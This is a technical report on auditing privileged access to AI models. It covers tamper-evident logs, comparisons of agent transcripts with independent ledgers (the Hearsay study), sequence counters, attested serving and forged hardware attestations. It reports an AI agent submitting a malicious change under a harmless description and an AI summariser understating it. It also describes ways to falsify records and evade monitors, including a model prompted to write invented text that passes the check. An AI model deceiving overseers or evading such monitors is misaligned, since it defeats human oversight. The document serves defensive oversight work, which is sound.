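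### Opening part of a transcript

A transcript may contain material that the auditor shouldn't see, such as a colleague's medical details. Selective disclosure lets the auditor check one part without receiving the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key. They derive the event keys from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out any others. But anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

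A developer can also build a small Merkle tree over each session, with a separately salted hash for each message, and log the tree's root as the commitment. To reveal one message, the developer provides that message, its salt and a short inclusion proof.

Selective disclosure brings back the problem of selection, though. The developer could open only the three test questions, and they would match both the log and the benign summary. The auditor therefore has to choose which messages to open and know how many there are. If the entry states the number of messages and the auditor checks it against the tree, the auditor can at least see that 38 messages remain closed. The developer might also offer to black out names and figures, but "a plan to [removed] the [removed] authority" would not tell the auditor what was planned.

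### What a sample can catch

Suppose the log gains 50,000 entries a year, five of which hide a serious abuse behind a misleading summary. An auditor who opens 500 transcripts at random has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of picking at least one of the five. The auditor would have to open nearly 6,500 to have an even chance. The executive needs only one session, which a 1% sample would miss 99 times out of 100.

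A random sample is better for measuring how reliable summaries are overall than for catching rare abuse. If all 500 sampled summaries are fair, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the year's summaries are misleading, but that could still be up to 300 summaries. To catch rare abuse, the auditor should also take a second sample from long sessions, sessions run by account administrators, and sessions soon after a change of credentials, which are riskier. The auditor should choose both samples only after the developer has deposited the transcripts, so that the developer cannot prepare just the files the auditor will read.

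### Writing the summary afresh

Programs will have to do much of the reading, and their accuracy varies widely. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares a report with the record before it and looks for unfaithful claims, guided by the kinds of error they had found earlier. On 419 reports it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights performance on faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower with a one-line request, so a good part of the accuracy came from telling it what to look for.

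Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results with a smaller model. It accepted 66 of 99 claims, whereas they accepted 36 after reading the logs themselves. The model erred in the agent's favor, which is the worst kind of error in an audit.

The reader of a transcript can also adopt the point of view of whoever is in it. In METR's investigation, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description. The AI agent that summarised this for the investigators did not make clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR judged the summary "substantially misleading", although it saw no outright lie. Another AI agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the summary may have overstated the concern. The executive's transcript would be full of talk about tests and scenarios, which such a reader might well accept.

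The auditor can reduce these risks by answering fixed questions from the transcript before anyone sees the logged summary. Some questions could be standard, such as whether the user sought control over a public body, and others specific to the session, following Xu and colleagues. A second reader would then answer the same questions from the logged summary alone. For the Rivera session, the answer to "What did the user have the model produce?" is "a plan to take over an election authority" from the transcript, and probably "test results" from the benign summary. Comparing answers works better than comparing two summaries directly, since any two honest summaries will differ.

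### When the transcript is "lost"

If a storage failure has destroyed the Rivera transcript, the auditor can't use the hash in the log to check the summary, even though the hash is still valid. Under Zhao's rules, the verdict on the summary is UNDECIDABLE. The hash doesn't even show that a transcript existed, because a submitter can put 32 random bytes in the field and nobody can tell them from a real hash. The custodian's receipt shows that a file arrived, but if the file was encrypted, only a test opening shows that it contained a transcript.

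A missing transcript is more suspicious when honest transcripts rarely go missing, so good storage makes a convenient loss much harder to explain away. Suppose that all five abusers in the same 50,000 entries arrange for their transcripts to be lost. If 1% of honest transcripts also disappear, there are about 505 losses, and 1 in 101 conceals an abuse. If only 0.1% disappear, there are about 55 losses, and 1 in 11 conceals an abuse, which is few enough losses to investigate them all.

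The developer should also agree in advance on what happens if a file is lost, such as suspending the privileged access of the account named in the entry until an investigation ends. Otherwise, losing the file is the executive's best option. When privacy law or a retention period requires deletion, the custodian can submit a signed entry with the reason and date, and destroy the salt along with the file so that nobody can later test guesses against the hash.

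### What the commitment binds

A commitment binds the developer to whatever its system hashed. If that was an invented conversation, the auditor's new summary would accurately describe a session that never took place. The procedure is strong against a user who writes a misleading summary but cannot alter the transcript, and much weaker against someone who controls the software that produces the transcript.

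Records can also be inaccurate before anyone hashes them. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it reviewed differed in places from what had run, though all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI had supplied those transcripts and attested that they were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

Careful reading does not reliably find such alterations. In the *Hearsay* experiments, the best reader noticed only about half of the altered records. An auditor could also rerun the logged prompts through the model, which might expose invented answers but would not reveal a real conversation swapped for another real one.

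## Comparing the log with records its author does not write

A careful reader can miss a false transcript because nothing else in the developer's files conflicts with it. An auditor can find a conflict only by comparing the transcript with an independent record, meaning an account of the same session by a party the submitter does not control. *Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, provides the best measurement of how much such a record adds. The paper's 28 deliberately false records all passed their own hash check.

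### Sixteen agent frameworks, each with one writer

The study concerns AI agents, not staff with privileged access. An agent's harness is the software that calls the model, runs tools for it and records what happened. Like the developer in the invented case, the harness takes part in the events and is the only source of the record.

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but only the framework wrote to it, and one of the three added a checksum that it computed itself. The other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model did the search and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Verdicts from another company's model matched on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. Human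 annotators rechecked verdicts on other properties and agreed on 26 of 33, just under the study's 80% threshold. The search left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The 28 false records came from aider, a coding tool. In 14 runs the researchers made it leave the model's reply out of the record. In the other 14 they made it add a statement that the model had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

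### What readers could and could not tell

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on fourteen programming tasks, twice each, in each of five harnesses. Three AI models from different companies then read the records and identified what had been wrong with the program in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. So the records were useful to someone who already trusted them.

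To test whether readers notice a false record, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed one message, altered one (for instance, turning a failed test into a pass), or added an invented one. The changes were subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
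|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also accused two honest records in five.

Missing material was even harder to detect. Asked whether each aider record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both models did well at detecting the invented statement when asked the same question, and Claude flagged it every time. But when the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, which is the kind of question an auditor usually asks, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

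The models also overstated how many of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Each model had to mark these quotations, and the share it marked was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who reports that the transcript supports the summary should therefore also state who wrote the transcript.

### A ledger outside the agent software

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on, even if it leaves this activity out of its record. Dai and colleagues therefore logged both kinds of activity separately. A proxy, which is a program that relays messages, logged every request to the model and every reply. The sandbox around the harness logged each program started, each file changed and, in later runs, whether each program reported success or failure when it ended. The harness could not write to the proxy's log. The researchers call the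 combined logs the ledger and compared it with the harness's record in four steps.

1. Split the record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
2. Look for every unit of the ledger in the record. A unit that only the ledger contains is an omission.
3. Look for every unit of the record in the ledger. A unit that only the record contains is an invention, or a real unit that somebody has reworded.
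4. Set aside differences that a fixed list of exemptions explains, such as error messages the harness legitimately writes itself.

The matching is nearly word for word and does not require a reader's judgement. On the 28 aider records, it found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented statements.

A harder test used 115 altered records from runs with a different model, for which nobody had yet written matching rules. The comparison flagged 109 of them, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. After the researchers read these records and added exemptions, the number of false alarms fell to 1.

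Adding exemptions after a test makes any method look better, so Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before running a further test with three harnesses and GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of those 84, but each was in fact missing material. In a later test of two more harnesses under the same rules, the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, and there were again no false alarms among 56 unaltered records.

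Reading and rerunning a transcript do not show whether one real conversation was swapped for another. To make sure that the zero did not come from rules too loose to catch anything, the researchers ran a control check that compared 190 honest records with the ledger of another run of the same task, and the rules flagged every one. A swapped transcript would therefore fail the comparison as long as the auditor has the right ledger.

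### What the ledger missed

Both misses among the 66 came from one harness. In one of them, a change to the run's final tool output made a failed test appear in the record as passed. The sandbox would have logged that the test program failed, though not what it printed.

The search for inventions also does not cover the user's prompts, because no recorder captured them being written. This gap matters more in an access log, where an auditor mostly wants to see the prompts. A gateway in front of the model receives the prompts actually sent, so a developer could compare the logged prompts with those, but the study did not measure how well that works.

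Exemptions can hide altered or invented text. One altered test output raised a finding, but the exemption for shortened outputs cancelled it. The researchers also drafted an exemption for any text containing aider's standard error messages, but dropped it because an attacker could quote one of those messages in invented text. The exemptions they kept depend on where a unit sits in the record and what the harness did with it.

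They then gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add invented material that would pass. All 65 of its attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the rule checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

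A harness can also give the model false output. In 11 runs the researchers had the harness replace a failed test's output with a passing one before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy logged the false version too. The sandbox's log of how the test program had ended revealed all 11 replacements. If the ledger had covered only the conversation with the model, it would have contained only the false result.

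The biggest assumption is that the ledger's operator is honest. To test this, Dai and colleagues fetched the model company's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs with the first three harnesses, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the company returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Where nobody else holds a copy, the researchers claim only that the ledger is a consistency check under the operator's control. In the Rivera case, the developer runs the harness, the ledger and the model, so nobody else holds a copy.

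The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and most altered records contained a single change. The detection rates may not hold for long sessions, and they don't cover cases where an executive can edit the ledger.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Some records are incomplete even though nobody meant to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved record still looks complete. In the study, the saved records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls that GPT-5.5 sent, affecting 19 of the 28 runs. Similar omissions could easily occur in an access log. If a developer's software writes an entry only when the model returns an answer, the log would omit the requests that a filter blocked, which are the ones an auditor would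 most like to see.

Ordinary programming errors can also lose entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and writes each step to a shared ledger file. The file was complete when one process wrote at a time, but it silently lost 9.66% of its records with two processes writing at once and 31.32% with eight. No records were lost in tests when each process waited its turn, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the file also skipped damaged lines without a warning. A Merkle tree built over a file with missing records would still verify, because it covers only the records in the file.

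Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's own files, sometimes returned information from a file while the audit log showed no access to it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an entry that existed but lacked the file's name. Either gap would make it hard for a company to find out who had read a particular file. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly classed the flaw as "important", fixed it on 17 August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. A customer who had not read about the flaw would have had no reason to distrust the earlier entries.

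Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings produced no entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

An outside auditor could look for accidental gaps by running test sessions from its own account. It would use the unrestricted model at unannounced times and in unusual ways (several requests at once, a request the filter blocks, a session cut off halfway), then check that each test reached the log. These tests would have caught all the gaps above if the auditor had thought of the right cases. They would not catch an executive who removes only their own sessions from the log.

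### Making every request pass the recorder

The ledger in the Hearsay study could reveal omissions only because the harness had to go through the proxy to reach the model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking all of each harness's other network connections, and no outside connection succeeded.

In computer security, a component in this position is called a reference monitor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which places one in front of agents' tool calls, repeats James Anderson's three criteria: the monitor must act on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. All three are hard to meet. According to the paper, its own monitor is only partly tamper-proof and relies on a text matcher that an adversary could get around.

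Whether the monitor captures every access depends on where it sits. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor at the level of tool calls captures only the actions an agent declares. Its own monitor sits at the only point where an isolated machine exchanges data with the outside. In the invented case, a recorder built into the developer's chat page would capture only the people who use that page. It would miss an engineer who sent requests straight to the servers or loaded a copy of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) onto a spare machine. The recorder therefore has to sit directly in front of the model, and the weights have to be unreadable from anywhere else, which are requirements on all the building's computers rather than on the log.

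Developers should attack their own recorder, because design review alone can miss defects. Jing had assumed that a sandbox that blocked an agent from writing outside its folder would also block deletions there. In a test with real commands, the sandbox blocked a deletion on the same drive but allowed one on another drive, with no error message. Jing's benchmark also found four other defects in the system that design review had missed.

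If every request passes through one point, that point can number the requests. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recorders at five places an agent can't avoid: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and handing a task to another agent. Each recorder keeps a counter for each channel that only goes up, and every entry carries the next number. Suppose the gateway numbers the sessions on the day of the Rivera entry 5,200 to 5,207, and the log receives all of them except 5,204. The auditor can tell from the log alone that a session is missing. Entries lost through concurrent writes would leave the same kind of gap, provided the gateway assigns each number before anyone tries to write the entry.

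The executive can evade the counter in a few ways. If the developer's software numbers entries when it submits them, it can leave out a session without giving it a number, so no gap appears. If the missing session was the last of the day, the gap appears only when the next one arrives, so the gateway should report its latest number to the log every hour, even when nobody has used the model. The counter also covers only the channels that have a recorder. Sardianos and colleagues call this guarantee "channel-relative" and propose that the operator publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not. An auditor could then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has disappeared. The paper describes a design and leaves its calibration open.

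A counter does not detect a false entry that is in the correct position in the sequence. The Rivera entry, for example, is number 5,205 and corresponds to an actual session.

### Records that could contradict the Rivera entry

To contradict a log entry, an auditor needs a record from another source that covers some of the same content. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates the decision about what an agent may do from the four places where a company enforces it: the network, the identity system, the machine and the data. Each place provides a different view of the same session. A developer already runs most of the systems below for reasons unrelated to auditing. This helps because the staff who run them have less reason to expect an auditor to read the records.

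| Independent record | What it contains | What it could contradict | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | The device, the times, the number of requests and the amount of data | The name, if the session came from the executive's laptop. The transcript, if it has too few requests | An executive sitting at Rivera's own laptop |
| Processor-time accounting | The computing time used and the amount of text generated | The transcript, if it is too short for the computing used | Who used the model, and what for |
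| Storage reads | The files and model weights that each account opened | The purpose, if nobody opened the test set for ticket 4471 | Anything the user typed or pasted in |
| Identity service | The key that opened the session, and recent changes to credentials | The name, if an administrator had just added a key | Who touched the key |
| Tool-side logs | The searches, emails and uploads the model carried out through tools | The summary, if the searches concerned real officials | A session that used no tools |

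Suppose the executive deposits an invented transcript in which Rivera asks three questions about elections and the model declines each one, generating about 900 tokens in total. But the gateway counted 41 requests over two hours, and the accounting system recorded 60,000 generated tokens. The auditor can reject the transcript because it doesn't match these counts, without learning anything about the plan. Neither system needs to store the text of the conversation, so a developer reveals little by showing these records to an outsider.

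An executive who knows about the two counts would invent 41 dull exchanges totaling 60,000 tokens. The gateway and accounting records would then match the transcript, and only the storage reads and tool-side logs could still conflict with it. If the executive kept the real transcript and submitted the misleading summary with its "extended scenario", all the counts would match the entry, and the auditor would have to read the transcript to find the problem.

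The records also have to identify each session in the same way. Otherwise, one afternoon's work may appear as one connection in the gateway's records, forty jobs in the accounting system and three sessions in the log. The developer should attach one session identifier at the gateway and pass it on to every other system. Some innocent differences will remain, such as a request that the software sent twice after a failure. The developer and the auditor should agree on the rules and exemptions before comparing anything, as in the GPT-5.5 test. But with an exemption such as "ignore failed sessions", the executive could hide a session by labelling it as failed.

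The records being compared must also come from different writers. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires that the list of changes an agent made to a set of documents match, item for item, the list of changes its log records as approved and carried out. This check exposes a log entry with no change behind it, or a change to the wrong document. But the same software supplies both lists, so a dishonest version could make them agree. Tallam's design joins the evidence from different systems into one record, which is convenient for an investigator. An auditor should still ask for each system's own log, because whoever writes the joined record can remove any conflict between the logs before writing it.

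### When one person administers them all

The five records are worth much less if one administrator can edit them all. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering for reviewers who can all fail for the same reason. They apply it to panels of AI auditors built on one model, but the arithmetic suits records too. Let q be the chance that a single record fails to expose the false entry for reasons of its own, and γ the chance of an event that disables all of them at once. With k records, the chance that none exposes it is

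γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Suppose q is 0.2 and there are five records. If nothing can disable them all, γ is 0 and the false entry survives with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is instead a 10% chance that the executive can get the common administrator to alter every record, γ is 0.1 and the probability rises to just over 10%. Adding more records under the same administrator cannot bring it below 10%. The executive in the invented case administers accounts and may be able to grant themselves access to the rest, so γ could be close to 1.

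A sixth record would help if someone outside the developer kept it. If the developer rents its processors from a cloud company, that company's bill shows how much computing the developer used, and the executive can't edit it. The bill is too coarse to expose one session, but it would show a copy of the model running for weeks on machines with no log entries. An outside search service also keeps its own log of the queries the model sent. Sardianos and colleagues similarly conclude that a single organisation's systems can't defeat a recorder who colludes with the culprit. At most, a design can make the collusion show up as an inconsistency between organisations' records.

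Ghanem and Al-Bander also propose grading a record by the strongest opponent it can withstand.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent itself |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The provider, or an operator with access to the machine |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree whose root outsiders have seen | The provider, before submitting them |
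| 3 | Records made inside hardware that proves which code it runs | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

The Rivera entry has grade 2 at best, because the outside body holds the tree head, and grade 2 allows this kind of false entry. The five records have grade 1 while the developer runs them. They would reach grade 2 if the systems signed them and sent a hash of each one to the outside log every hour. The executive would then have to falsify all five within the hour, before knowing what the auditor will ask. An administrator who plans ahead can still change what the systems record, so changes to their settings should require a second person and be logged.

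Two further scales grade the auditor, one on who appoints and pays them and the other on whether they depend on the same model and tools as the system under audit. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the developer's model to read self-reported logs gets 0, however strong the legal mandate. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that a 2 on one scale need not be equivalent to a 2 on another, and that splitting a level on one scale would change the grades of audits that had stayed the same. They also calculate detection rates from values they chose, not from measurements. The scheme therefore works better as a list of questions than as a score.

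The grades also leave out how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that repeatedly read 3,413 public web addresses and recorded a hash of each page. It excluded 82 addresses because it may not have read the whole page, and for 74 of those its software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A hash can be valid even if it covers only half a page. If the developer's gateway keeps only the first part of each long session, the executive could ask the three test questions first and the other 38 after the cut-off. Each record should therefore state whether the observation finished, which sessions it covers, and what it leaves out and why.

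If a developer will hand only some of these systems to an outsider, it should start with the gateway's counter and the processor accounting. They contain no prompts or outputs, so the developer has little commercial reason to withhold them, and together they can reveal sessions missing from the log and transcripts shorter than the sessions they record. The identity service is harder to hand over because the developer needs it to run the company. Instead, the service could send its logins and the key registrations directly to the outside body, through a connection that the account administrators cannot change.

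## Having the serving system write the entry and run only what is logged

All the records compared so far are made alongside a session, and the model answers even if they are inaccurate. In a stricter design, the serving system, meaning the software and hardware that run the model, writes the entry from the request it receives and runs the model only after the log has accepted that entry. The executive then can't word the summary or skip the entry. This protection works only if the serving system runs the code it is supposed to run and nobody can run the model anywhere else. Both conditions are hard to meet when the developer owns the machines.

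### Decryption that leaves a trace

Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, describes a compromise he made with his parents as a teenager. When he went out in the evening, he left them a sealed envelope saying where he was. They could open it if he didn't come home, and if he did, he could see whether they had opened it. Decrypting a file leaves no such sign, because anyone with the file and the key can do it in private.

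Ryan therefore locks the key inside a hardware device that does very little. The device remembers the root hash H of the last version of an append-only log that it saw. Someone who wants to decrypt a set of requests R takes these steps:

- ask the device for H;
- enter R in the log;
- get from the log its new root H′, an inclusion proof that R is in the tree under H′, and a consistency proof that this tree extends the one under H;
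- give all of this to the device.

The device checks the two proofs, decrypts R, and replaces H with H′.

A dishonest log operator could still split the log after H, showing the device a branch with the request and everyone else a branch without it. To prevent this, Ryan gives the device a second function, which signs its current H together with a fresh value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date joined to that day's closing value of a stock exchange. Readers can then check that H belongs to the log they have been reading. If somebody stops them from querying the device, they should assume that the agreement has broken down.

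Ryan leaves it to other access controls, not the device, to determine who may request a decryption and for what reasons. He suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect make the device. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a version that replaces the single device with several trustees. Each trustee holds a share of the key and uses it only after verifying that the request is in the log.

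Software builds pose a similar problem. A programmer who uses a build service writes the build instructions, and the people who install the result want to know which source code went into it. SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, calls for provenance, a statement of what a program was built from and how. At its third level for builds, the service writes and signs the provenance and keeps the signing key where the programmer's build steps cannot reach it. A programmer who submits bad source code then can't make the provenance name different source code, though whoever runs the build service still can.

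### How a processor shows what it is running

An AI model is far too large for Ryan's small device, so the design relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. On current server processors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Both are meant to protect it even from the hypervisor, the program on the host machine that runs the virtual machines.

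Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software a processor has loaded into its protected area. The verifier sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing that number, a hash of the loaded software (called a measurement), and a little data chosen by that software, such as a public key. The signature can be traced to a certificate from the chip maker. The verifier compares the measurement with the one it expects.

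Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own check. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, combines an Intel or AMD report with one from an Nvidia GPU. *PAL\*M* (2026), which attests operations on large generative models, assumes that an attacker controls the host machine, so the protected software has to get the GPU's report itself before it trusts the GPU.

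Once a report passes the verifier's checks, the verifier can release a key. Intel runs a verification service, separate from the cloud company that owns the machine, and a key server can require a signed token from that service before releasing a key.

### The design, step by step

No developer is known to log privileged access this way, but each part of the method exists somewhere. Three steps take place before anyone uses the model.

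1. The developer puts the hash of its serving software in a public log and gives the code to the outside body, which builds it independently and checks that it gets the same hash.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key between itself and the outside body, so that neither can decrypt them alone.
3. When a protected machine starts, the serving software generates a key pair inside the environment and obtains reports from the processor and the GPU, the first of which includes the new public key. Each holder of a key share checks that the measurements match the published hash. It then sends its share, encrypted to that public key, along with the log's latest tree head.

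The other steps repeat for every request.

4. The user's badge signs the request.
5. The environment checks the signature and hashes the whole request with a salt, including any instructions the user cannot see. It writes an entry with this hash, the signing key, the hashes of the weights and the software, the declared purpose and a sequence number, and sends the entry to the log.
6. The log operator returns a new tree head, an inclusion proof for the entry, and a consistency proof from the last head the environment saw. If anything is missing or wrong, the environment does not run the request.
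7. The environment runs the model on the bytes it hashed. It logs a hash of the output in a second entry that refers to the first, and withholds the output until the proof for that entry arrives.
8. The environment encrypts the request, the output and the salts for the outside custodian and sends them off.

The order within step 7 matters because the executive could otherwise read the answer and cut the power before the system sent the second entry. The first entry would still be in the log, but the auditor would not know what the model had replied.

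In the invented case, the executive at Rivera's keyboard asks for a plan to take control of an election authority. The environment hashes that request and sends the text to the custodian. The executive cannot deposit a dull conversation about refusals instead, because the environment writes its own transcripts and accepts none from anyone. An honest session by Rivera would now send different bytes to the log than the executive's session, so an auditor who opens the file can tell them apart.

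Logging takes little computing, because the proofs stay short even for millions of entries. The delay is a bigger problem. If the operator signs a tree head once a second, each request can wait up to a second before the model starts and another second after it finishes. A person would hardly mind, but an agent making thousands of calls would slow down badly.

A failure of the log also stops the model. PAL\*M treats attacks that only stop the system as out of scope, which suits an access log, because a model that isn't running does no harm. But the developer will want an emergency switch that lets the model run without the log, and whoever controls that switch can use the model without being logged. A second log operator on standby would be safer.

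### Which fields the auditor can rely on

| Field | Where its content comes from | What it shows if the environment is sound | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The environment hashes the bytes it gives the model | The model received this text | Whether the text is true, for instance if it quotes the result of a test |
| Output | The environment hashes it before releasing it | The model returned this text | What the user did with it |
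| Model | The environment hashes the weights it has decrypted | This file of weights ran | Whether the developer has described the file correctly |
| Signing key | The environment checks the signature | Somebody with access to this key signed the request | Who that was |
| Declared purpose | The user types it | The user gave this reason before seeing the output | Whether it was the real reason |

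The first four fields all become trustworthy because the environment produces or checks their content, so the submitter can no longer choose it. The machine cannot measure who is behind the key or what the purpose is, because both are outside it. The earlier remedies for these two still apply, such as notices to Rivera and tickets that a manager opened in advance.

The declared purpose improves in one respect, because the developer can no longer write it after the session. Ryan's fresh value can also date the entry. If the environment includes the previous day's stock-exchange close, the entry can be no older than that close and no newer than the auditor's saved tree head.

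If an agent's software falsifies a tool's output before the model receives it, as in one of the tests by Dai and colleagues, an attested serving system would log the false result as part of the request, so the auditor would still need the tool's own record.

A model-written summary can also become more reliable, because the published code can include the summarising step and outsiders can check that neither the user nor the declared purpose influences it.

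### Relatives already in use

The largest system built from these parts is designed to keep no record of what people ask. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that Apple introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. A user's phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public append-only log of software images. The servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after returning the answer.

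An access log can use the same machinery to make a server prove that it keeps a record, rather than that it keeps none. The big difference is who enforces the check. The phone protects its owner by refusing to send data to an unlisted server, but in an access log the person sending the request is the one under suspicion, and would be happy to use a server that logs nothing. The holders of the weights key therefore have to enforce the check, by refusing to release the key to an unlisted server.

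Apple also checks the hardware. It photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, several of its teams cross-check the servers on arrival, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its provisioning controls for the year to April 2026.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Attestation relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that Apple had not yet put all the protections in place and planned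 to add them during testing.

Publishing the software lets outsiders find its flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the company's researchers earned $150,000 from Apple for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute's code. Every attestation was presumably valid while the flaw was there, because attestation shows which code is running, and the flawed code was the approved code.

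Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, is less far along. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, validated the design, spending 21 person-days on the architecture and 64 on selected components, including the attestation code and a transparency log. Google says the attestation that would allow deeper independent checks is planned for later releases. The audit is useful, but it describes the system at one time, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

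Microsoft's Signing Transparency Ledger is closer to the SLSA idea. It records each time certain Azure services sign a software release, and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. The ledger runs in a trusted execution environment, which also holds the signing keys and applies the admission rules. The operator therefore can't admit a submission that fails the rules without compromising the environment.

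Each entry includes the build information and measurements of the service running in production, so a reader can compare them and try to reproduce the build. However, the service's own team submits the build information, so it needs checking like any other submitted field. As of 2026, the documentation lists four services, including Azure's attestation service and the ledger itself. The ledger records software releases, not who used them.

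Microsoft also describes a weakness that an access log would share. After a serious failure, the operator can start a successor ledger that continues the old one. A malicious operator could start it from an earlier point and drop the latest entries. To guard against this, people can keep their receipts and check that the successor still contains the matching entries. An auditor can make the same kind of check with saved tree heads.

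### Forged attestations

All the gains in the table depend on genuine attestation reports, and researchers have repeatedly forged them since autumn 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack first disclosed in October 2025. With physical access to a server whose status was fully up to date, the researchers obtained a key that let them sign any report for Intel's environments. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU work without protection while the checks still succeeded.

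The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. An engineer's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that the attack took about 15 minutes. Intel's verification gave the highest trust level even to a forged report with nonsensical measurements.

Other attacks followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers work from ETH Zurich that AMD made public in April. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) and *Mior* (2026) also concern AMD. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, attacked both AMD and Intel processors but forged reports only on Intel's. The attacks differ a good deal in the access they needed.

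| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | False Intel reports, and a passed Nvidia check for unprotected GPU work | Physical access to a server |
| Fabricked | False AMD reports that made a malicious software image pass as a trusted one | Control of the host's software and firmware, with no physical access |
| Insecure Despite Proven Updated | The secret behind the keys that sign reports, on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors | Software only |
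| Mior | False AMD reports that verify as valid | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the machine's start-up software) |
| DDRop | False Intel TDX reports | Control of the server's software and brief physical access |

The access listed for Mior comes from Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*. The equipment for DDRop costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

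Updates can close some of these holes. AMD issued them against Fabricked for three generations of processors, and a key holder can refuse machines that lack them. But in the attack on first-generation SEV-SNP, someone who could run code in old firmware extracted a secret that later firmware still depends on. Such a processor may correctly report the latest version and still be untrustworthy, so the key holder should stop accepting that generation.

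The physical attacks have no simple software fix. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update, and both companies place such attacks outside what their products promise to resist. Their advice amounts to trusting whoever runs the data centre. That is sensible for a bank renting machines from a large cloud company, but a developer that logs its own executives' use of its own machines is itself the party with physical access.

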